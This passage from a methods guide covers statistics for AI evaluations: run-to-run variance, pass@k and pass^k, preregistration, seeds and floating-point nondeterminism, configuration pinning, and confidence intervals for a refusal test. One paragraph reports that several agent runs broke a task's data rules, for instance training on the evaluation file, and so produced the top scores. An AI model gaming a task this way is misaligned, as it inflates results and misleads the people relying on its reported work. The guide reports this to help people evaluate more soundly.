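These numbers treat the 500 problems as fixed. With 36 runs, a team can learn which agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but it may still be wrong about software problems in general. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The simple formula from the first section gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one such run, which includes both the variation between runs and the choice of problems. The squares of these two parts add up to the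 square of the total, so the choice of problems must account for another 1.5 points, which further runs would not reduce.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, published in September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took the opposite approach and repeated a single task many times. An agent had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored the program on a million flights the agent never saw, by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They ran three agents on each of two models, 52 times per pairing. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing, 0.0107.

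Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model and found that the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each. They estimate that distinguishing such agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. A larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average than a smaller one, a gap of seven standard errors, yet the smaller model scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs. The study used one task, which can't show how agents rank on others, and the run counts are only a rough guide because they are based on score differences chosen after seeing the data. A team planning its own test should calculate its run count from the smallest difference that would change its decision.

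### Pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also let a team measure something that an average hides. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose the team ran m trials on an item and c of them succeeded. The estimates for that item are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score is the average over all items. Each formula looks at every possible set of k trials out of the m and counts the share with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. If two of five trials succeed, there are ten possible pairs of trials. Seven contain a success and one contains two, so pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1. The team needs at least k trials per item, and more than k gives a steadier estimate.

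Pass@k suits questions about what a model can do at best, such as whether it can ever find a working attack on a network, because an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success needs only one. Pass^k suits questions about reliability, such as whether an agent that handles refunds will follow the rules every time. The two scores can differ widely. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on office software, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than one attempt across four models.

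A report on a refusal test has to state what counts as a success. If success means compliance, pass@5 is the share of requests that the model complies with at least once in five tries, and a high value is bad. If success means refusal, the equivalent safety measure is pass^5, the share of requests that the model refuses all five times. The two shares add up to 100%.

An agent's average success rate can improve much faster than its reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low even for recent models, and smaller models were often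 at least as consistent as larger ones. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and one benchmark had just 26 usable tasks, so other set-ups may give different results. Their argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on the exact figures, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

### Reporting the best run and stopping early

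Pass@k can legitimately use the best of several attempts because the report gives the number of attempts. Presenting the best of several complete runs as a typical result is misleading. If the refusal team ran its 200 requests five times and reported only the lowest failure rate, the reported rate would average about 6.5% for a model whose true rate on those requests is 8%.

The same thing happens when a team tries several versions of an agent and reports the leader. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of 5,024 runs of small coding agents, includes three modified agents that led early screening. On new tasks, two scored about 0.4 points lower than the original agent. The third scored 4.1 points higher, but that gain did not pass the planned test across different code repositories. A version that leads a small screen usually does so partly by luck, so the team needs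 to test it again on new items before reporting an improvement.

The top result may also be invalid. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on the file meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, and without them the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend checking every run against the rules before ranking any.

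Stopping as soon as the result looks good is harder for readers to detect. Suppose two models are equally safe, and a team tests them in five equal batches, checks for a significant difference after each batch and stops when it finds one. Each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, but the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance. If it needs to be able to stop early, perhaps because each trial is expensive, it can plan the five checks and use a threshold of about 1.6% at each, which keeps the overall rate at 5%.

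### Writing the plan down and splitting the items

Readers can trust that a team did none of this if it wrote its plan down before the test. This is called preregistration, and the International Network describes it as best practice. In its version, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they start work with the model. For the refusal test, a few lines would be enough:

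> We will test Model A on 200 requests, running five trials of each at temperature 1. The main result is the average compliance rate. An increase of 4 points over the previous model would delay the release. We will repeat any trial that ends in a connection error, up to three times, and we will not check the results before the last trial is finished.

A team with a plan can still explore its data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* includes a table that labels each finding by how it arose. For example, the comparison of variation within and between pairings was planned, while the finding that some agents gained more than others from a better model was exploratory. Plans also go wrong. A team that discovers a broken grader halfway through should fix it, report the change and, if possible, give the result under both the old and new grading rules. The plan is much more convincing if outsiders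 can verify its date, which they can't do if it is only a file on the team's own computer.

The plan should also state which items are for tuning and which are for the final result. According to the AI Security Institute, tuning with better prompts, tools and similar techniques can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The International Network refers evaluators to the institute's protocol and adds a third set of two to five items for trying things out by hand. The team then tunes on 70–80% of the items and keeps the rest for the final result.

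These shares suit a capability test with thousands of questions better than a small refusal test. With only 50 of the 200 requests left for the final run, the team could detect a difference between two models only if it were about 12 points or more. A refusal test usually needs little tuning, so the team could reverse the proportions. If it used 8 of its 40 groups to settle the prompt format and the grader's instructions, it would keep 160 requests for the final run, and the standard error for one run would be 2.1 points.

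A set of items is no longer a fresh test once a team has changed its agent after seeing the results, because the set has become part of the tuning. *Contain, Conform, Compare* reports that its experiments used up almost all of its validated tasks. A team that expects to test many versions should set aside several final test sets at the start.

### When only one run is affordable

One run on many items is a reasonable design for estimating an average failure rate. The ordinary standard error from a single run already accounts for both the choice of items and the randomness of the responses, so the confidence interval for requests of this kind is valid without repeats. A team with a small budget should therefore spend it on more items if they are cheap, and state that it ran one trial per item.

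With only one run, the team can't tell how much of the variation comes from the model's random choices, so it can't calculate the narrower interval for its fixed list or estimate pass^k. It also should not call the model consistent or treat a lead of two or three points over another agent's single run as an improvement. An estimate of run-to-run variation from a similar evaluation is better than none, but the report should name its source.

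The team can often repeat part of the test. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot of two or three runs on half of their problems gave a usable estimate of how much further repetition would help. In the refusal test, the team could pick one request at random from each of the 40 groups and run it twice more, for 80 extra trials. With so few failures, the estimate would be rough, but it would show whether the model's answers change often or hardly ever.

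The team has to choose which requests to rerun without looking at the results. If it reruns only the 16 requests that the model complied with, to check whether the failures were real, some will turn into refusals by chance. Removing those from the count can only lower the failure rate, because the 184 requests that the model refused were not also rerun to see whether any would become failures.

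## Fixing and recording seeds, model versions and environments

Repeated runs show how much random sampling changes a model's score only if everything else stays the same. A team can fix some conditions with a seed or a version number, but for those it can't control, such as how busy the model provider's servers are, it can only record when and how it ran the test.

### What a seed can fix

With the same software, the same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers. An evaluation can draw on such sequences at several points:

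- item selection, if the team tests a random part of a larger set
- answer order, if the software shuffles the options of multiple-choice questions
- example choice, if each prompt includes a few solved examples picked at random
- sampling, when the model picks each token
- training, which uses random numbers for things like the order of the data

It is best to give each step that uses randomness its own seed and to record every seed. If all the steps share one random number generator, adding a single shuffle at the start changes every random choice that follows.

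A seed controls only the random number generator. Results can still vary because of rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic, a web page that changes between two runs of an agent, or a provider's update to the model. A language model grader also makes random choices, so it needs a separate seed or, if that isn't possible, several gradings of the same response.

Fixing one seed can make a run repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the score varies between seeds. Suppose the refusal team uses seed 1, finds 16 compliances and repeats the run ten times with the same seed. If the arithmetic were exactly repeatable, the team would find 16 every time and still not know whether seed 2 would give 12 or 21. To measure the variation, it has to run several seeds chosen in advance and report the results for all of them.

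Even five seeds can be too few on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) resampled results from three mathematics benchmarks and found that averages over five seeds still varied substantially. One benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. With a within-item variance of 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the average of five runs, even if the team only wants to measure accuracy on those 30 problems.

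### Why temperature zero still gives different outputs

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the sampling seed has no effect. The same prompt still often gives different responses, partly because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, the first step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens at each later step, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and then 101.6, which rounds to 102. If this total is one token's score and another token's score is 101, the order of the additions determines which token scores higher. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, has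 similar precision, between two and three significant digits.

The order of the additions depends on the hardware and on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core of a graphics processor (GPU) computes complete sums for its share of the requests. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds up the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change how the software divides the work.

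Rounding usually makes no difference because the most likely token leads by a wide margin, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Each chosen token affects the ones after it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the response. If the near-tie comes at the first word of an answer to a harmful request, rounding could determine whether the model refuses or complies.

Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads, which can vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes and rejects this explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and the steps a model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which core finishes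 first. According to the lab, the main cause is the changing batch size. Yuan and colleagues' measurements hold under either explanation, because they deliberately varied the batch size and hardware. If the lab is right, a test may repeat exactly on a lightly used private machine and still give different results from the same model on a busy public server.

### How large the effect is and what removes it

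Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix slows generation. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of the lab's two versions.

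Yuan and colleagues measured how scores varied when they ran four models at temperature zero under twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation across the set-ups was 9.2 points on AIME 2024. It was 1.0 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems, although more than 90% of the responses differed somewhere. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, the standard deviation was zero on AIME and 0.1 points on the larger set.

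FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It was nearly as repeatable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory. They recommend using FP32 when reporting a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they recommend doing several runs with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars.

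They also argue that sampled runs need more repetitions in BF16 than in FP32, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 64 runs on AIME, the DeepSeek model's average varied more between set-ups in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). When a model samples at random, rounding mainly stops a fixed seed from reproducing the same response, because after one token changes, the rest of the response is in effect a new draw. A team that runs several seeds and reports the spread has probably already accounted for this variation.

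Later work shows that fixing one cause can leave others in place. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of responses differed, depending on the model and task. Standard settings for repeatable arithmetic made runs identical within each format but did not remove the differences between formats. Du and colleagues then recomputed the last step in FP32 only where the top two tokens were nearly tied. This raised the share of identical responses by up to 36 points and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more. *MarginGate* (2026) divides earlier remedies into those that change the arithmetic everywhere, like the two from 2025, and those that check every token against a repeatable calculation.

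The software used to run a model can also change its results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that switching between two implementations of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, changed the output text on 39% to 55% of mathematics prompts, depending on the model. Repeated runs with the same implementation differed on fewer than 1%. Verma also summarises *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compared five inference engines, the programs that run a model. With the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware, one model's mathematics score varied by 16.6 points between engines, and the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards varied by 8.9 points. Some of these differences came from the engines' default settings, which a team can correct once it knows about them.

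Responses can differ in their text and still produce the same result. In one of Du and colleagues' programming tests, only 26% of responses were identical in both formats, but 98% had the same outcome when the code was run. Most safety teams therefore need identical text only when someone has to replay a particular response exactly, for instance to investigate an incident.

### How often refusals flip

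*The Instability of Safety* measures refusals most directly. Erik Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language model graded each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one grade across the 20 responses. Across the five seeds at a single temperature, the share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

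The grader caused some of these flips. One Qwen model gave exactly the same response all five times to 154 prompts at temperature zero, but the grader still gave mixed grades on 9 of them. Larsen had left the grader at its default temperature of 1. The flip rate also depends on the boundaries between grades. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average across the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

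The flip rate is the share of prompts with at least one result that differs from the others, so it rises with the number of runs, while the average failure rate does not. A flip rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the overall score is wrong by 25%. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and more at high temperatures. That is good advice when the result for each prompt matters, as with a list of known attacks, but it is less useful for an average over requests of this kind.

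The flips were also very uneven across types of request. In the most detailed analysis, which covered a Llama model, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but readers can infer little about any one type of request from a single flip rate for a mixed set.

Raising the temperature can increase or decrease the failure rate. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures at temperature zero and more of them as the temperature rose. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses were less coherent. This is another reason to test at the temperature users will get.

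Batching alone rarely changes whether a model refuses a prompt. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared results for the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature zero. In the first study, of three small models, automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of safety results. One person then reviewed 63 candidate changes and judged 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. At that rate, the refusal test would have one changed result in every three runs. A larger study of 15 models found rates between 0% and 2.4%, and the upper end would mean about five changed results per run. The best predictor of these changes was how often a model's text changed at all, which a team can check easily.

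Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had flipped earlier. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, 22 flipped again. With vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which applies the kind of fix that Thinking Machines Lab proposed, none did. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those flips. The setting is therefore worth using for anyone who runs their own models and can accept slower responses.

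### Training seeds

A claim such as "this training method makes models refuse more often" is about a method, and one model trained with that method is a sample of one. Asking that model more questions only makes the estimate of its failure rate more precise.

Suppose a team trains five models with the same method but different seeds, and the models comply with 5%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 11% of the 200 requests. The average is 8% and the standard deviation between models is 2.2 points, so the standard error is 2.2/√5, or 1.0 point. With only five models, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, from 5.2% to 10.8%. If the team had trained only the first model and run the test 100 times, it would have reported 5% with a very narrow interval. It could not have learned from those 20,000 responses that the method's average is 8%.

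The five models should differ in every random part of the method. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) cites work by Bouthillier and colleagues that found several sources of randomness in training besides the seed that researchers usually report. If the method selects training examples at random, each model needs its own random selection. A team comparing two methods has to do this for both.

Few teams can afford to train a large model from scratch five times. Most start from one existing model and repeat only the later training, which is reasonable as long as the report limits its claim to that starting model. A team that can afford only one trained model should describe the result as a fact about that model.

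### What to pin

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports that scored the same model about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark. The reports used different scaffolds. One was the benchmark's official scaffold, but the maintainers had since moved its version label, so even that version was hard to recover. To prevent this, a team has to pin each component, which means recording an identifier that always refers to exactly the same thing.

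**Model version, provider and precision.** Providers often offer both a dated name for one model version and a general name that they can point to a newer model without notice. The team should use the dated name and record the date of the run. For an open model, the team should record the exact weights, numerical format, inference engine, GPU type and number, and batch size, since reporting "temperature zero" doesn't specify any of these.

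**Prompts and output settings.** The record should include the full text that the model received, including any system prompt and the template that marks where the user's message starts. It should also include the token limit and the share of responses that reached it. Verma ran one model on the same mathematics problems with different limits, and it scored 0.08% with 8 tokens, 52% with 256 and 93% with 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59% of the responses were cut off, and reporting that figure would have warned readers that the score was too low.

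**Scaffold and grader.** The record should give the commit hash, a string that identifies a saved version of the code, for the scaffold and any grading program. For a language model grader, it should give the dated version and temperature as well as the name and instructions. It should also include the rule that extracts the answer from the text. Verma applied three such rules to the same saved responses and got scores from 55% to 90%.

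**Packages and containers.** A list of package versions covers the libraries that the test uses. A container bundles the program with its libraries and files, so that it runs the same way on other machines. A report should identify the container by its digest, a long string computed from its contents, because the owner can move a tag such as "latest" to a different container at any time. None of the eight agent benchmark papers that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited gave a digest. Publishing only the recipe for building the container is weaker, because the same recipe can produce a different container a month later. The team should also keep a copy of the container in case the owner deletes the original.

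Complete pinning leaves fewer possible explanations when two teams get different scores, but it doesn't guarantee the same score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores differed between computing clusters with the same model, seeds and sampling settings, and agents' scores vary even on the same machines at temperature zero.

### Time, memory and processor limits

In Anthropic's 2026 experiments with Terminal-Bench 2.0, lifting the resource limits raised the success rate by 6 points. When Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the resources reduced that share to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway.

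Above three times the recommended amount, extra resources made the test easier. When the limit was removed, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. On one statistics task, models that began by installing standard packages ran out of memory under tight limits before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed little memory.

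The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and the score was 1.5 points higher with five times the memory. A confidence interval does not account for such differences, because every task in a run has the same limits. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards with scepticism unless the configurations are documented and matched.

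It also recommends specifying, for each task, both the resources guaranteed to the program and a higher limit at which the machine stops it. The gap should be wide enough that brief spikes in memory use don't stop the program, but not so wide that the score changes. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Other benchmarks need their own check, for example one run at each end of the range.

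Time limits cause a similar problem when the model runs on someone else's servers, because slow servers leave the agent fewer steps before its time runs out. Anthropic has noticed that success rates change with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect, and suggests running tests at several times and on several days. A limit on steps or tokens depends less on server speed, so a team can use it as the main limit and set a generous time limit as a backup.

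In a safety evaluation, infrastructure failures usually make a model look less dangerous. An agent that runs out of memory halfway through a hacking task gets the same score as one that could not begin it. The report should therefore count these failures separately and give the number of tasks that ran. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure difficulties.

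### A configuration record for the refusal test

The refusal test uses no agent, so its record is short. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, version of 1 October 2026, requested by its dated name |
| Provider and time | The developer's own servers, 3 November 2026, 09:10 to 09:50 UTC |
| Precision, engine and hardware | The developer does not disclose them |
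| Sampling | Temperature 1, at most 1,000 tokens; no response reached the limit |
| Sampling seed | The developer does not accept one |
| Other seeds | Order of the requests: seed 7. No random choice of items or examples |
| Prompts | The request alone, with no system prompt; full text in the released file |
| Safeguards | All on |
| Test software | Commit 4e1b9c2, with a list of package versions |
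| Container | Full digest in the released file; the team has kept a copy |
| Grader | Language model B, version of 15 August 2026, temperature 0, rubric version 3 |
| Limits and errors | 60 seconds per request, up to three retries; none needed |

For an agent, the record would also include the scaffold's commit, the available tools, internet access, the step limit, and the guaranteed and maximum memory and CPU for each task.

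If the provider exposes no seed, the report should say so and explain what that means for anyone who repeats the test:

> The provider does not accept a seed, so repeating the evaluation will produce different responses. We have kept all 200 responses and their grades. Anyone who repeats the evaluation should compare their failure rate with ours and its confidence interval, rather than comparing individual responses.

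If the provider accepts a seed, the team can send 20 requests twice with the same seed and report how many pairs of responses match. If 12 of the 20 pairs match, the seed is still worth recording, but the team shouldn't call the run repeatable.

Silent changes are harder to handle because a provider can update the model or its servers without changing the model's name. If only a general name is available, the report can say, "We requested Model A by its general name on 3 November 2026. The developer does not disclose which version answered." For a test that lasts several days, the team can also send the same dozen harmless prompts at temperature zero each morning. Small differences late in the responses are normal, but if most responses suddenly begin differently, the model or its servers have probably changed.

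The team should then keep the results from before and after the change apart:

> Runs 1 to 3, on 3 to 5 November, had 15, 16 and 18 compliances. The responses to our daily check changed on 6 November. Runs 4 and 5, after that date, had 27 and 29. We report the two periods separately and do not know what the provider changed.

An average of all five runs would be 21 compliances, or 10.5%, which is not a good estimate of the failure rate in either period.

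## Computing a confidence interval for one score

The refusal team has recorded the conditions of its run and counted 16 compliances in 200, a rate of 8.0%. To put an interval around that rate, it has to state the estimand, identify the independent unit, choose a method, and report the method and confidence level. The first two steps matter most. Here, a better formula moves each end of the interval by less than a percentage point, while a different estimand can make the interval less than half as wide and a different unit can make it 70% wider.

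### The estimand

The interval can describe these 200 requests or all requests of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The report analyses the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

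NIST compared ways of computing the interval on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. Its interval was much too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because it includes variation from the choice of questions. The same interval was valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on questions of that kind. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same data depending on which accuracy they estimated.

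An interval for a fixed list takes at least two trials per item. If the model complied in a share pᵢ of the K trials of item i, then

SE for the fixed list = √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1)] / n

With five trials per request, the refusal test had a standard error of 0.58 points for its own list of requests, so the interval would run from 6.9% to 9.1%. The grouping of the requests doesn't affect this interval, because the team isn't treating them as a sample from a larger set. With one trial per request, the team can only report the usual interval and say that it is too wide for this purpose.

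The intervals in the rest of this section are for requests of this kind unless the text says otherwise.

### The independent unit

The simple formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes n independent results. The refusal test has 200 results but only 40 underlying requests, each worded in five ways. Suppose the model complied with all five wordings of one request, three wordings of each of two others, two wordings of a fourth and one wording of each of three more. It refused every wording of the other 33. All 16 compliances then come from seven requests. If the team had not thought of the request with five compliances, the failure rate would have been 11 in 195, or 5.6%, instead of 8%.

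The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if one wording's result gives no information about the others, and 1 if all five always match. When every cluster has m items, clustering multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For these results ρ is about 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 1.9 to 3.3 points, and the normal interval widens from 4.2%–11.8% to about 1.5%–14.5%. The 200 requests provide about as much information as 67 unrelated ones.

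Miller recommends a formula that needs no separate estimate of ρ and also works when clusters differ in size. In slightly simplified form, it is

clustered SE = √[Σ over clusters (sum of s − s̄ within the cluster)²] / n

where s is one result and s̄ is the overall average. In the refusal test, an average group has 0.4 compliances. The group with five is 4.6 above that and adds 4.6², or 21.2, to the total. Each of the 33 groups with none adds 0.16. The total is 43.6, and √43.6/200 gives 3.3 points, as before. Almost half of the total comes from a single request, so the standard error is itself only a rough estimate.

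Miller measured how much accounting for clustering changes the standard error on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. MGSM is the most similar to the refusal test, because it also repeats each question in other words. Miller concludes that the published intervals for Llama 3 on reading tests are probably too narrow.

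Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how often such intervals are wrong. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants built from each template. For each of four sampling methods, Qiu then drew 1,000 samples of 100 problems and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained the model's score on the whole set.

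| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary intervals that were right | Cluster bootstrap intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

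The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in all four designs, so a reader could not have noticed the problem from the interval alone. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, did much better, but its intervals were still too narrow with ten templates.

Some groupings matter less. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in GSM-Symbolic, while the code repositories that supply SWE-bench's tasks typically explained about 3%. But drawing 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

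The team can find the unit in a new test by asking which items it would have had to replace together. If dropping a passage removes six questions, the passage is the unit. In tests of agents, the unit may be a repository, a simulated company or a family of similar tasks.

A test with very few clusters can't measure the variation between them. Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from a pilot or from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates and a ρ of 0.74, this multiplies the standard error by 2.77, from about 3.4 points to 9.4, which is close to the true spread of 9.2. Across the clustered designs, the widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. The remedy failed for pass@16, where intervals for ten templates contained the true value only 76% of the time.

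### Why five trials of 200 requests are not 1,000 observations

Repeated trials of one request also form a cluster, because later runs largely repeat what the first one showed. The section on planning gives the size of the error from treating these trials as independent when the requests are unrelated. The error is larger when the requests come in groups.

With the variances from that section and a ρ of 0.5, five trials reduce the standard error only from 3.3 points to 3.1. The correct interval is 1.9% to 14.1%. Treating the trials as 1,000 independent observations gives 6.3% to 9.7%, which is less than a third as wide.

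The team should average the five trials of each request and use the 200 averages as the data. Miller's formula then accounts for the groups as before. The shortcut √(p(1 − p)/n) works only when every score is 0 or 1, so for averages such as 0.4 the team needs the standard deviation of the averages divided by √n. Miller notes that the Llama 3 report used the shortcut for fractional scores too, which made those intervals too wide. The open-source evaluation software Inspect averages repeated trials correctly, according to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024).

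### Normal and Wilson intervals

The normal interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. It works because the average of many independent results follows a bell curve (the central limit theorem). With few items or a rate near 0% or 100%, the distribution is lopsided, and the standard error estimated from the observed rate is also unreliable.

Wilson's method tries every possible true rate and keeps those that would make the observed score unsurprising. For each candidate rate, it uses the standard error that the score would have if that rate were true. The result is

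[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 16 in 200 it gives 5.0% to 12.6%. If the true rate were 5.0%, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the observed 8.0% would be 1.96 standard errors too high. If it were 12.6%, the standard error would be 2.3 points and 8.0% would be 1.96 standard errors too low.

The team can also adjust Wilson's interval for clusters by replacing n with the effective number of items, here 67, which gives 3.6% to 17.0%. This interval is about as wide as the clustered normal interval of 1.5% to 14.5% but sits higher. The lower end of the normal interval is hard to believe, because a true rate of 1.5% would mean three compliances in 200 on average, so observing 16 would be very unlikely even with clusters.

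### Bowyer's objection to Miller

Miller holds that the central limit theorem suits any evaluation with many questions and scores with finite variance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised tests often have too few questions. Experts are expensive. For example, CUAD, a test on legal contracts, has only 510 documents and cost an estimated $2 million to label. Reporting a score for each category also splits large benchmarks into small sets of questions.

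They tested the methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true success rates between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Normal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. When a model got everything right or everything wrong, the normal interval had zero width. A later section covers this case, which matters for low failure rates.

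Wilson's interval performed well at every sample size. So did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For 16 compliances and 184 refusals, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(17, 185) distribution, which runs from 5.0% to 12.6%, the same as Wilson's. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Here it runs from 4.6% to 12.7%. Standard software computes all three in a line or two of code.

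Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. On small tests, Miller's clustered intervals were too narrow as well, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave the right coverage at every test size. The comparison somewhat favours that model, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. When they drew the true success rates from a different distribution than the analysis assumed, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than normal ones.

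Both sides agree that every score needs an interval and that ignoring clusters makes the interval too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. They deliberately don't say how many questions make the approximation safe, since that depends on the test. They argue that nobody needs to find this threshold, because the better methods are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large tests. This argument is convincing for a single pass-or-fail score. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson's interval for pass-or-fail scores.

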